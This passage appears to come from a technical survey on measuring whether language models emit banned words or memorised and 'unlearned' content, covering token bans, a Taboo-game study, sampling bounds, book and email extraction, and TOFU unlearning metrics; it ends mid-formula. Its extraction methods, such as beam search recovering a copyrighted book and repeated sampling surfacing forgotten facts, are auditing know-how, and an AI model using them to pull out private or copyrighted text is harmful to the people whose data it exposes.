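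Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, measured the forbidden word's log-probability in nine open models and reported that "do not mention X" makes X more likely. Their main comparison doesn't establish this, because it is between the word's probability soon after the instruction and its probability after a long stretch of other text, and a model may be more likely to repeat a word that appeared recently. The paper also defines a better score, the word's log-probability in a matched prompt without the instruction minus its log-probability with the instruction. This score still combines the effect of naming the word with the effect of forbidding it. Separating these effects would require a third prompt that mentions the word without forbidding it.

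### What a token ban does to other words

A hard token ban removes a token however probable the model makes it. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) points out that the absence of a masked answer reflects the decoder, not the model. If a ban covers every way of producing the word, the violation count is guaranteed to be zero, so the ban's side effects need to be measured instead.

The first effect is on the remaining tokens. *(G)I-DLE* (2025) explains that the decoder renormalises them just as it does after truncation. Truncation cuts unlikely tokens, so Z, the total probability that remains, usually stays close to 1, but a ban often removes the most likely token and so lowers Z much more. In the running example, the leading token has a probability of 0.50 and the target 0.04. Banning the leading token gives Z = 0.50, which doubles the target to 0.08 and the combined share of the thirty tail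 tokens from 3% to 6%. Banning the two leading tokens raises that share to 12%. A ban can also make another token reachable. If top-p at 0.9 is applied after only the leading token is banned, it keeps the target, which it excluded before the ban.

Kamijo, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding-Level Taboo*, measure the cost of such a detour as

injected surprisal = log₂(p(preferred)/p(forced)),

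where both probabilities come from the model before the ban. Forcing the model from the token at 0.50 to the one at 0.25 costs 1 bit. After "Donald", where GPT-2 gave "Trump" 0.96, any other token costs at least 4.6 bits. They tested the effect on school mathematics problems by blocking the model's two most likely tokens again and again. When they did this only at the start of words, Gemma-3-12B-it still solved 81% of 100 problems. When they did it in the middle of words, it solved 1%. A model can often begin a different word, but once it has written half of one, it has few sensible ways to go on. Computer code offers almost no synonyms, and there even blocking at the start of words brought nearly every model to zero.

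Long ban lists cause this kind of damage in ordinary prose. When Paech and colleagues banned the first tokens of 8,000 overused words and phrases, another model's quality rating of Gemma-3-12B's stories fell from 68 to 28 out of 100, and the stories contained misspellings and incoherent passages. Their alternative waits until the complete phrase has appeared, then goes back to its first token and multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10s), where s is a strength between 0 and 1. At s = 0.2, the factor is one in a hundred. If a user asks for an essay on tapestries and "Tapestry" has a probability of 0.99, the penalty lowers it to 0.0099. The next candidate, "Mural", has a probability of 0.0005, and min-p at 0.1 discards it because that is less than a tenth of the probability of "Tapestry". The model can therefore still use "Tapestry" in an essay about tapestries.

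Paech and colleagues tested this with ordinary prompts and with prompts that demanded the banned phrase. At s = 0.4, the method removed about 90% of the unwanted phrases on ordinary prompts and allowed them when the prompt demanded them. Counting violations on ordinary prompts alone wouldn't distinguish this method from a blanket ban that let a few phrases through. Going back and trying again reduced the rate of text generation by 69 to 96%, depending on the length of the list of banned phrases.

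### Playing Taboo

In Taboo, a player describes a word for others to guess without using the forbidden words on the card. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) transcribed 194 Italian cards for *Don't Say It!* and had two open models write descriptions of up to 30 words. They compared Gemma-3-4b-it's descriptions with no rule, a rule in the prompt, two kinds of ban, and internal steering.

The first ban takes the stems of the forbidden words before the model starts writing, then blocks every token in the vocabulary that begins with a stem or is itself the beginning of one. The second checks each word against the stems after the model finishes it, and goes back only if the word matches. Internal steering uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal state into recognisable components, to find the component most active for each forbidden word. As the model writes, steering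 pushes its internal state away from the average of those components, without blocking any tokens.

A description complies if it contains no forbidden word, no word with the same stem and not the answer itself.

| Method (Gemma-3-4b-it) | Complies | Contains a forbidden word exactly | Answer in Gemma's top ten guesses | Answer in gpt-oss-20b's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 34.0% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 9.3% |
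| Rule in the prompt | 91.2% | 2.6% | 11.3% | 3.6% |
| Tokens banned in advance | 98.5% | 0% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Ban on detection | 96.4% | 0% | 17.0% | 8.8% |
| Internal steering | 55.7% | 31.4% | 21.1% | 5.7% |

The model avoids the forbidden words on 34.0% of cards without being given them (first row). Compared with this baseline, the prompt adds 57 percentage points and steering adds 22. The figures also depend on what counts as a violation. One passage of the paper gives 56.7% for steering instead of 55.7%, and the 1-point difference matches the 1% of descriptions that gave away the answer.

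With both bans, all of Gemma's remaining failures came from giving away the answer. The second model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, did this much more often. When it wrote without reasoning first, banning tokens in advance removed every forbidden word, but 17.5% of its descriptions contained the answer, compared with 3.1% under the prompt. When it reasoned first, the ban lowered overall compliance from 97.4% to 92.3%. Banning the words closest to the answer can apparently make a model more likely to use the answer itself, which the prompt never explicitly told it to avoid.

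The ban in advance also blocks harmless words. One card asks for "accipicchia", an Italian exclamation of surprise, and forbids "per la miseria", a similar exclamation. The program treated "per" (for) and "la" (the) as forbidden stems and blocked 2,171 tokens, including the start of "larghezza" (width). Over all cards it blocked an average of 469 tokens, less than 0.2% of Gemma's vocabulary. But "per" and "la" are among the most common words in Italian, so adding up the probability of the blocked tokens at each position would show the damage better than counting them. With the ban on detection, both words stayed available and Gemma still produced no forbidden words.

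### How well the descriptions work

A description can comply with the ban without being useful, so Candussio and colleagues also had both models act as judges. They gave each judge a description without the card and measured the probability it assigned to the first token of the answer as the next token. They reported both the raw probability and whether the token was among the judge's k most likely, for k from 1 to 10. They reported these graded scores only for the word to be guessed, not for the forbidden words.

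The rule in the prompt achieved 91.2% compliance but produced the least helpful descriptions by the top-ten measure. The bans did better on both compliance and helpfulness. The researchers suggest that a model given the instruction becomes overly cautious and vague, while a ban forces it to find a precise paraphrase.

A single description accounts for most of the average raw probability of prompted descriptions, which seems to contradict this result. With Gemma as the judge, that average was 0.00069, higher than for any other method. The highest single value was 0.127, which adds 0.00066 to the average over 194 cards, or about 95% of it. The top-ten share counts that description as one hit, so it adds only 1/194 to the share.

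Neither judge is a good substitute for a person. When people described cards to each other after some thought, the guessers were right 85% of the time, while Gemma ranked the answer's first token in its top ten for 25% of those descriptions. The first-token problem in Rana's study may also distort this score. Human guesses support the ranking of bans over prompts. People identified the answer in 38.1% of descriptions written under a ban, 31.0% of those written under steering and 23.4% of those written under a prompt. These percentages match 24 of 63, 9 of 29 and 15 of 64 descriptions, samples too small to rule out chance.

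Steering looks like a reasonable compromise in these scores, with low compliance but informative descriptions. However, 44.8% of the steered descriptions that people read had switched from Italian to another language, most often English, French or Spanish. A description in English will rarely contain an Italian forbidden word, so some of the 55.7% compliance may come from changing the language rather than avoiding the idea. The models also used greedy decoding, which yields one description per card. If steering lowered a forbidden word's probability from 0.90 to 0.55 at some position, the model would still write the word, and the count would show no effect. Recording the forbidden words' probabilities at each position, in Italian and in translation, would show how much steering suppresses the idea. Repeating the test in other languages would also be useful, because Italian words change their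 endings a great deal and stem-based bans may work differently in languages where words change less.

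## The chance that a word appears in many samples

If a model has been told to avoid a word but still has a 0.001 probability of using it in each answer, a test of 50 answers has only about a 5% chance of including the word. The instruction will therefore probably look successful. If the model later gives users a million answers, about a thousand of them will contain the word.

To predict what happens in a given number of samples, let p be the chance that one sample contains the word. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − p. If k samples are independent, these chances multiply, so the chance that all of them lack the word is (1 − p)^k, and

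P(at least one appearance) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

The k here is a number of samples, unrelated to the cut-off in top-k sampling. Solving for k gives the number of samples a researcher needs to see the word at least once with confidence c:

k ≥ ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p).

If a word has probability p of appearing in each independent sample, the number of samples needed to see it at least once with probability c is ln(1 − c)/ln(1 − p), rounded up. For p = 0.001 and c = 0.95, that is 2,995 samples. When c = 0.95 and p is small, the number is close to 3/p, because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p.

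| Chance per sample | In 10 samples | In 100 samples | In 1,000 samples | Samples needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 29 |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 29,956 |
| exactly 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

A word with a probability of one in a thousand appears once on average in a thousand samples, but some batches of that size contain it several times and 37% don't contain it at all.

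The formula puts soft suppression and hard exclusion on the same scale. In the running example, the target word has a probability of 4% at temperature 1 with no filter. The decoding settings change its chance of appearing at that position as follows.

| Setting | Probability per sample | At least once in 20 samples | At least once in 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, no filter | 4.0% | 56% | over 99.9% |
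| T = 1, top-p 0.95 | 4.1% | 57% | over 99.9% |
| T = 0.7, no filter | 1.7% | 29% | 97% |
| T = 1, top-p 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 200 samples, the lower temperature seems to make almost no difference, although it more than halves the word's frequency. The chance of at least one appearance is a poor measure of change when k is much larger than 1/p, because it is close to 100% both before and after the change. It is also insensitive when k is much smaller than 1/p. If a word's probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0005, its chance of appearing in 20 samples falls only from 2% to 1%, while its chance of appearing in 1,000 samples falls from 63% to 39%. To detect a halving, a researcher should choose k so that the word would appear once or twice on average before the change.

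### What zero appearances can prove

If a researcher draws 200 samples and never sees the word, its probability could still be above zero. The upper bound is the largest p that would leave at least a 5% chance of such a run. Solving (1 − p)^200 = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/200) ≈ 0.0149.

The 95% upper bound is therefore about 1.5%. If the word's true probability were higher, it would be absent from fewer than 5 in 100 such tests. Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the bound.

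Whether 1.5% is low enough depends on how common the word was to begin with. If the word had a probability of 4%, zero appearances in 200 samples are good evidence that something has reduced that probability by more than half. The same result is very weak evidence for a word that had a probability of 0.4%, because 45% of such tests would produce no appearances even if nothing had changed.

The bound also depends on how the researcher spreads the samples over prompts. Two hundred samples from one prompt give a bound for that prompt, while one sample from each of 200 randomly chosen prompts gives a bound for the average over all such prompts. That average can hide large differences between prompts. If the model produces a word every time on 1% of prompts and never on the rest, the average is 1%, and 13% of these 200-prompt tests would miss the word.

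The samples must also be independent. A program that restarts the random number generator from the same seed for every request may produce the same answer 200 times, which counts as only one sample. Independent samples can still contain duplicates, and removing them would distort the estimate. If a model has a 30% chance of giving a particular answer, that answer should make up about 30% of the samples.

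### Bounds for yes-or-no and graded scores

Most tests of unlearning used one greedy answer per question. In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) proposed sampling many answers instead and reporting upper bounds on how much the next answer might reveal. They give each of the n sampled answers a score X between 0 (reveals nothing) and 1 (reveals everything), then summarise the scores.

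If the score is only ever 0 or 1, as when an answer either contains a word or doesn't, they use the binary leakage bound. Let S be the number of answers that contain the word. The bound is the value of p at which S or fewer appearances would have probability α:

Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = α,

where the sum runs from i = 0 to S and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i answers out of n. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson bound. Its confidence level is 1 − α, so α = 0.05 gives 95%. When S is 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, which leads back to the 1.5% for 200 samples. A single appearance raises the bound to 2.35%.

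Other scores are graded. ROUGE-L, for example, measures how much of a reference answer's word sequence the model's answer reproduces. For these, Scholten and colleagues use the general leakage bound. Let Fₙ(x) be the share of sampled answers with a score of x or less. Then

P(X > x) ≤ 1 − Fₙ(x) + ε, where ε = √(ln(1/α)/(2n)).

The added term ε comes from the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the observed shares can be from the true ones. With 200 samples at 95% confidence, ε = √(3.00/400), or about 0.087. So even if all 200 answers score 0, the upper bound on the chance of a higher score is 8.7%. The bound can't go below 8.7% even at x = 1, although no score can exceed 1.

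| Samples, all scoring zero | Binary bound (95%) | General bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 3.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 2.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.2% |

The general bound is looser because it must hold at every threshold x at once, and because ε is the same whether the observed share is near a half or near zero. It also tightens more slowly as samples are added, since ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples. Reducing ε to 0.1% would take about 1.5 million samples, whereas the binary bound reaches 0.1% with 2,995.

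A researcher who cares about only one threshold can avoid most of this drawback by choosing the threshold in advance. If a ROUGE-L score above 0.5 counts as a leak, for example, each score becomes a yes or a no, and the binary bound applies. The binary bound is also the obvious choice for measuring whether a single word appears, since that result is already a yes or a no.

Scholten and colleagues also give bounds for the average score and its standard deviation, and a quicker measure for use during development, the expectation-deviation score:

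ED = mean + 2 · standard deviation.

The mean and standard deviation both come directly from the sampled scores, and developers can change the factor of 2 to suit the risk. The standard deviation makes rare leaks count for more. If 1% of answers contain a word, the mean is 0.01 but the ED score is about 0.21. But for yes-or-no scores, the ED score doesn't always rise with the leak rate. A model that reveals the word in half of its answers scores 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5, while one that always reveals it scores 1.0, because its answers don't vary. The ED score also doesn't account for the number of samples, so if the word never appears, the score is 0 whether the researcher drew ten answers or ten thousand.

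### Clean greedy answers and revealing samples

The framework's best-known result concerns a version of Llama 2 that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Scholten and colleagues asked it questions about the books and counted an answer as a leak if it contained the keyword for that question. Judged by its greedy answers, the model appeared to have forgotten everything. But some sampled answers contained keywords, and for 38% of the questions the binary bound was above 10%.

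The 10% is an upper bound on the leak rate, but the measured rate is probably close to it. In the standard setup, with 1,024 samples and 99% confidence, the bound passes 10% when about 80 answers, or 8%, contain the keyword. A greedy test misses such a word because the word is never the model's first choice.

Scholten and colleagues claim in their introduction that simple sampling retrieves "most if not all" of the unlearned or toxic information. The Harry Potter result supports a weaker claim, because the bound was 10% or less for the other 62% of questions. Some keywords may also be easy to guess without knowledge of the books. However, the standard setup samples with top-p at 0.9, so any keyword the filter excluded could not appear, and a looser filter might reveal more.

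A second experiment used TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors. On one question, pairs of unlearning methods had identical greedy scores, but the scores of 1,024 sampled answers were distributed quite differently. Later work extended these findings with leak@k, the expected score of the most revealing of k answers.

Scholten and colleagues also propose a remedy. They train the model to vary its answers less on questions about the forgotten content, and switch to greedy decoding when its average confidence in the most likely tokens exceeds 0.9. Both changes bring sampled answers closer to the greedy answer. This should help when the greedy answer doesn't contain the word, but when it does, the word would appear in more samples.

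### Exact probabilities under the deployed sampler

If a researcher already knows the exact text to look for, there is no need to sample. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, studied whether a model that has read the first 50 tokens of a training text would write the next 50 exactly. The usual test checks only whether the greedy continuation matches. They instead calculate the probability that the deployed sampler produces the whole continuation:

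P(x₁ … xₙ | c) = p′(x₁ | c) · p′(x₂ | c, x₁) · … · p′(xₙ | c, x₁ … xₙ₋₁),

where c is the opening and p′ is a token's probability after temperature, truncation and renormalisation. If even one token is outside the kept set, its factor is zero and so is the product. Hard exclusion is thus the lowest value on a scale that runs from 0 to 1.

The calculation was checked by drawing 1,000 continuations for each of 250 Wikipedia passages. The original text appeared as often as the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k predicts, where p is the chance that it appears in one sample and k is the number of samples.

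One of their examples shows how a greedy test fails. Pythia 12B, an open research model, ranked the original token first for each of the first 36 tokens of a continuation. It ranked the 37th original token second, so greedy decoding took a different token and never returned to the original text. With top-k sampling at k = 40, the model had a 16.2% chance of generating the entire original continuation, or about one in six.

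In a test on 10,000 emails from the Enron collection, which is part of the training data, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% under greedy decoding. With repeated sampling from the top 40 tokens, the share rose with the number of attempts but levelled off at 9.04%. Enough attempts will almost certainly produce a continuation that has a small probability, but roughly 9,000 of the 10,000 continuations had a probability of exactly zero, so no number of attempts could produce them.

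The large number of zeros is unsurprising, since excluding any one of a continuation's 50 tokens makes its probability zero. Garcés Arias and colleagues found that top-k at 50 excludes 8.1% of the tokens in human text. If these exclusions were independent, only 1.5% of 50-token passages would have a nonzero probability. The share was higher for the emails, presumably because the model had memorised some of them and because hard-to-predict tokens tend to cluster.

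Zeros also mean that averaging p before applying the formula can overstate how many passages will be extracted. Suppose 9,000 passages have a probability of 0 and the other 1,000 have a probability of 0.1. No number of attempts can extract more than 10% of the passages. But the average probability is 0.01, so for a thousand attempts per passage the formula gives 1 − 0.99^1,000, or almost 100%. Applying the formula to each passage first and then averaging the results avoids this error.

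Greedy decoding can also overstate what a typical user sees. When a passage counted as extracted only if a user had at least a 50% chance of obtaining it, Pythia 2.8B needed more than 17 attempts per passage to match the greedy rate. When the required chance was 99.9%, it needed more than 169. The extraction rate also depends on the filter. When the required chance was 10%, a single attempt extracted more emails with top-k at 2 than with top-k at 40, but with more attempts, top-k at 40 extracted more. This is expected, because a narrower filter makes the surviving tokens more probable through renormalisation but excludes more passages altogether.

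### Memorised books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) applied the same calculation to 200 books and 14 open models. The researchers moved through each book in steps of ten characters, took 100 tokens at each step, and computed the probability that the model would write the second 50 tokens after reading the first 50. A single pass over the sequence gives every factor in that probability, so the calculation takes less computation than generating even one greedy continuation.

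The results differ greatly between books, and the amount that counts as memorised depends on the probability required. The table gives the share of each book's text that lies in at least one continuation whose probability reaches the stated level.

| Model and book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
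| Llama 1 65B, the same book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B, the same book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |

A yes-or-no test would reduce each row to a single number and hide how quickly the share falls as the requirement rises.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extracted if its probability is at least 0.1%. The threshold is low because probabilities multiply across tokens, so a passage of 50 tokens with a probability of 90% each has a joint probability of only 0.5%. To check that unfamiliar text doesn't reach the threshold by chance, they tested Llama models on books published after the models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and well-known quotations, no passage reached the threshold. In one of these books, every passage had a probability below 10⁻¹³%.

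The threshold makes sense for evidence of memorisation, but not for single words. A model that has never seen a particular novel will still give thousands of ordinary words a probability above 0.1% in some context. It is more natural to compare a word's probability with its probability under a reference than with a fixed threshold.

A low probability under one decoder also doesn't guarantee safety under another. Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B with beam search, which follows several likely continuations in parallel and keeps the best ones. Starting from "Mr. and Mrs. D", they got the same near-copy every time. Random sampling would almost never produce the whole book, because each token adds a small chance of deviating from the text.

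### Events too rare to sample

It takes many more samples to measure a rare event than to detect it. For an event with probability p, the standard error of the estimate, as a fraction of p itself, is

√((1 − p)/(k · p)).

When p = 0.001, 2,995 samples give a 95% chance of detecting the word, but it appears only three times on average, so the estimate of p has a relative error of 58%. With 100,000 samples, the word appears about 100 times and the error falls to 10%. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* that a reliable estimate at this probability requires about 100,000 samples per passage.

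They faced this cost because they wanted to count continuations that differ slightly from the original. If up to two tokens in a 50-token passage may be replaced, there are already more than a trillion versions, too many to calculate one by one. Their solution is a beam search that obeys the sampler's filter:

1. The program extends each partial continuation with the 40 most likely tokens and calculates the exact probability of each result under top-k sampling.
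2. It keeps the 20 most probable partial continuations and repeats the first step.
3. At the last token it keeps all the extensions, up to 800, and adds up the probabilities of those that are within five edits of the original.

The total is a lower bound, because the search may have missed other versions but has counted none twice. The search takes about as much computation as generating 20 samples. For one passage of *The Great Gatsby*, the exact text had a probability of 0.143, and the lower bound for all close versions was 0.716.

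The method also showed that a model can produce close versions of a passage whose exact text has a probability of zero. With Llama 2 70B, 1,606 passages of the novel fell below the 0.1% threshold for an exact match but reached it when close versions counted. In 1,289 of these, the exact text had a probability of zero. In one case, the filter had made the exact string of tokens impossible, but close versions together had a probability of 0.777. The only difference was a space after a dash. The same problem occurs on a smaller scale when a model can still produce a banned word under another spelling.

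Beam search suits memorised passages because almost every token in them is among the model's first choices. Cooper and colleagues show that a 50-token continuation with a probability of at least 0.1% can depart from the model's first choice at most nine times. Beam search can miss suppressed words, however. In the earlier example, "syl" was the 30th most likely token, so a search that keeps 20 continuations would discard "sylvan" at once. It would then give a lower bound of zero, which is correct but not useful because it holds for any word.

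Importance sampling is better suited to rare words. The researcher changes the sampler so that the word becomes more likely, then gives each result a weight that corrects for the change. If a sequence of tokens has probability P under the real sampler and Q under the changed one, its weight is P/Q. The average weight of the samples that contain the word, counting all other samples as zero, estimates the word's true probability:

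estimate = (1/k) Σ P(x)/Q(x), summed over the samples x that contain the word.

Suppose a word has a probability of one in 100,000 and the changed sampler raises it to one in ten. In 1,000 samples, it now appears about 100 times, and each appearance counts as 0.0001. Dividing the total of 0.01 by the 1,000 samples gives the original one in 100,000. Ordinary sampling would need about ten million samples for 100 appearances.

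The estimate is correct on average, but it can be badly wrong in a single experiment. If half of the word's probability comes from texts that the changed sampler almost never produces, most experiments will give about half the true value, and their results may agree closely. Repeating the experiment with a different change to the sampler can help expose this error. The changed sampler must also be able to produce every relevant text that the real one can, and texts that the real filter excludes must get a weight of zero.

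Researchers can also extrapolate from common outcomes to rare ones, but this requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. Hayes and colleagues tested a method from earlier research on secrets planted in training data. The method fits a skewed bell curve to the perplexities of possible strings to estimate how many have a lower perplexity than the secret. It was designed for strings with a fixed format, such as phone numbers. Hayes and colleagues generated 1,000 continuations for each of five email openings and found that the curve fitted poorly. The shape of the distribution also differed between openings, so a curve fitted to one wouldn't work for another. Extrapolation may still be useful for a rare word, but only if the researcher first checks it against events common enough to count.

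### One position or a whole text

All the probabilities calculated so far start from a given text. The forced-path audit, for example, measures the chance that "sylvan" comes next at a point where a writer used it. A reader may care more about whether the word appears anywhere in a story that the model writes freely. The chance of that depends on the word's probability at every position and on how often the model writes passages where the word fits.

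Suppose a model writes stories of 300 words, and one story in ten contains a forest scene with five places where "sylvan" has a probability of 5%. Everywhere else, its probability is one in 100,000. The chance that a forest story contains the word at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ × 0.99999²⁹⁵ ≈ 22.8%.

For the other stories it is about 0.3%. The average over all stories is 0.1 × 22.8% + 0.9 × 0.3%, or about 2.6%.

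If an instruction or further training then makes forest scenes ten times rarer, the average falls to about 0.5%. The word's probability within a forest scene is still 5%, so an audit of fixed passages would show no change. Conversely, a model that writes about forests more often may use "sylvan" more, even if the word's probability in each suitable place has fallen.

The simplest way to estimate the chance that a word appears in free text is to generate many complete stories and count how many contain it. The binary bound then applies to stories instead of single positions. If the true chance is 2.6%, about five of 200 stories would contain the word, which is enough to detect the word but too few to estimate its chance precisely.

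A more efficient method uses the probabilities as well. Let h(t) be the word probability at the t-th word of a story, given everything before it. At each word, the program calculates h(t) and then lets the model continue. If the model writes the target word, the program goes back and draws that word again, so the finished story never contains it. For a story of N words, the chance that an ordinary story would contain the word is then

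P(at least once) = 1 − E[(1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(N))],

where E is the average over stories generated in this way. The formula is exact, provided that h(t) covers all the forms of the word that the program rejects. Each redraw raises the probability of the remaining words by a factor of 1/(1 − h(t)), and the product corrects for this. It is a form of importance sampling in which the changed sampler avoids the word instead of favouring it.

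The advantage is that every story contributes a probability, even if the model never selected the word. A forest story contributes 22.8% in the example, whereas simple counting would record a 0 about three times out of four. But the method can still miss rare scenes. If only one story in a thousand contains a forest scene, a sample of 200 will usually include none, and the estimate will be too low. The researcher would then have to generate extra forest stories and weight them by how often such stories occur naturally.

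Computing h(t) adds work because the program has to try the target word at each position without keeping it. To save time, it can skip positions where the word's first token is so unlikely that the word's total probability is negligible, or where the filter excludes that token and no other spelling is available.

The average number of uses per story differs from the chance that a story uses the word at least once. To estimate the average, the program lets the model use the target word as it normally would, sums h(t) within each story, and averages these sums across stories. If one story in a hundred uses "sylvan" ten times and the others never do, the average is 0.1 uses per story, but only 1% of stories contain the word. Models often repeat a word once they have used it, so dividing the number of uses by the number of stories can make the word look more widespread than it is.

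For short answers, a researcher can sometimes avoid random sampling altogether. Li and colleagues list the distinct outputs of a truncated sampler one at a time. Their program starts with the greedy answer, then goes back to the most probable alternative it hasn't yet explored and completes that branch greedily. They use the answers to improve results in mathematics and programming, but the list also gives limits on a word's chance of appearing. If the listed answers have a total probability of m, and those that contain the word have a total of a, then

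a ≤ P(word appears) ≤ a + (1 − m).

If the list covers 95% of the probability and the answers with the word add up to 2%, the true chance is between 2% and 7%. For a 300-word story, even a very long list would cover only a tiny share of the probability, so the limits would be too wide to be useful.

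## Unlearned models and the right reference

To judge whether unlearning has worked, a researcher needs to know how often a model that never learned the unwanted content would produce it. That rate can be well above zero. In *Leak@k*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025) sampled from a model trained without a set of invented facts. An automatic scorer judged about 17% of the model's answers correct, and for 62% of the questions it judged at least one of 128 answers correct.

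### What an unlearning test asks

Researchers call the content to be removed the forget set and the remaining training data the retain set. A retrained model is trained only on the retain set. Qiu and colleagues explain that unlearning traditionally succeeds if the changed model behaves indistinguishably from the retrained one. But retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, and outside auditors often can't obtain the data. Qiu and colleagues therefore adopt a substitute goal, that the model should no longer memorise the forget set but should keep everything else.

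Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions*, express the goal as a bound on probability. For every question x and every forbidden fact f,

P(the answer reveals f | x) ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance, and the model's general abilities must stay about the same. No model that samples without a filter could meet a tolerance of exactly zero. How small ε should be depends on how many answers people will request. To keep the chance of a leak in 1,000 answers to one question below 1%, ε can be at most about 0.00001.

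Meeting the bound for every question is hard. One forbidden fact in these tests is that the father of an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, is a civil engineer. A model may omit this fact when a question names the author, but state it when asked about the father of "a Taiwanese author known for leadership books". On indirect questions, two earlier methods reduced leakage by only 6.7% and 11.2%, while Kim and colleagues' system reduced it by 69.2%. Their system adds a component that checks each draft answer against a list of forbidden facts and rewrites the draft if it finds one, but it erases nothing from the original model. A service can therefore satisfy a bound on its outputs even though the underlying model still contains the forbidden facts.

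### Answer probability and the truth ratio

*TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) makes it practical to produce a retrained model by using invented facts as the ones to be forgotten. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of an existing model on all 4,000 pairs and another on only the retain set, the pairs that are not to be forgotten. An unlearning method then tries to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors from the first copy, and the second copy serves as the retrained model.

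The simplest TOFU measure is the answer probability, P(a | q)^(1/n), where a is the recorded answer to question q and n is its number of tokens. Like any length-normalised probability, it makes large differences in the probability of the whole answer look small. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024) reports an average of 0.99 for Llama 2 7B before unlearning and 0.15 for the retrained model. A 20-token answer with exactly these values would have a whole-answer probability of 0.82 before unlearning and about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ in the retrained model.

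The same retrained model scored 0.40 on ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the recorded wording. The model before unlearning scored 0.99. Much of a TOFU answer repeats the question, so a wrong answer can still overlap heavily with the right one. Reisizadeh and colleagues give the example "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of fantasy", which scores 0.8 although the right genre is historical fiction.

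The truth ratio compares wrong answers with the right one:

R = average of P(wrong | q)^(1/n) over five wrong answers / P(right | q)^(1/n),

where n is each answer's own number of tokens. The right answer here is a paraphrase, because training may have inflated the probability of the recorded wording. The wrong answers keep the template of the paraphrase and change the fact, as in "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance".

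If the right answer has a length-normalised probability of 0.8 and the wrong ones average 0.4, the truth ratio is 0.5. If unlearning then divides all these values by ten, the ratio is still 0.5, so the model still favours the truth, though the answer probability would have suggested substantial forgetting. However, the truth ratio doesn't measure how often the right answer will appear. It also understates the preference for the truth. If a right and a wrong answer each have ten tokens, a ratio of 0.5 means that the right one is about a thousand (2¹⁰) times as probable.

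### Forget quality

One might expect a model that knows nothing to have a truth ratio of 1, but in the Llama 2 experiment the average was 0.67 for the retrained model and 0.51 before unlearning. Maini and colleagues therefore compare each unlearned model with a retrained one instead of using a fixed target. They calculate the truth ratio of every forget question under both models and apply the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

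D = max |F_unlearned(r) − F_retrained(r)|,

where F(r) is the share of questions with a truth ratio of r or less. Forget quality is the p-value of this test, the probability of a gap at least this large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high value counts as good forgetting, and a value below 0.05 means that the test can tell the two models apart. *TULIP* (2026) still uses this measure.

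Maini and colleagues did not apply the test to answer probabilities, because two models retrained with different random seeds can assign different probabilities to the same answer even though neither was trained on it. They tried four simple unlearning methods, and none reached 0.05 when the forget set was 1% of the data. On larger forget sets, the models that scored well had become unusable.

A p-value is an awkward score because it depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the difference. A gap of D = 0.3 gives a p-value of about 0.05 with the 40 questions about two authors, but about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ with the 400 questions about twenty authors. A high p-value also doesn't prove that the models are the same, since they could have identical distributions of truth ratios and still differ on every question.

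Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, describe a model whose forget quality improved although it still recited answers from the forget set word for word. On a logarithmic scale where 0 is best, unlearning 1% of TOFU raised its score from −20.73 to −5.03. When they replaced the paraphrases with the original answers, the score was −31.05. This is a good reason to test several wordings. But a score of −5.03 still corresponds to a p-value well below the 0.05 threshold, so the test correctly detected a difference between this model and the retrained one. Interpreting a less extreme p-value as partial forgetting would be a mistake.

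### The most revealing of k answers

None of these measures predicts what a user will obtain by asking the same question many times. Scholten and colleagues' confidence bounds limit how much a single sampled answer reveals, while leak@k measures how much the most revealing of k answers does:

leak@k = E[max(S₁, …, S_k)],

where each S is the score of one sampled answer, from 0 (reveals nothing) to 1 (reveals everything). If every score is either 0 or 1, this is the familiar chance of at least one appearance, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

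To estimate it, Reisizadeh and colleagues draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and sort their scores from lowest to highest as s(1) to s(n). With s(0) = 0, the estimate is

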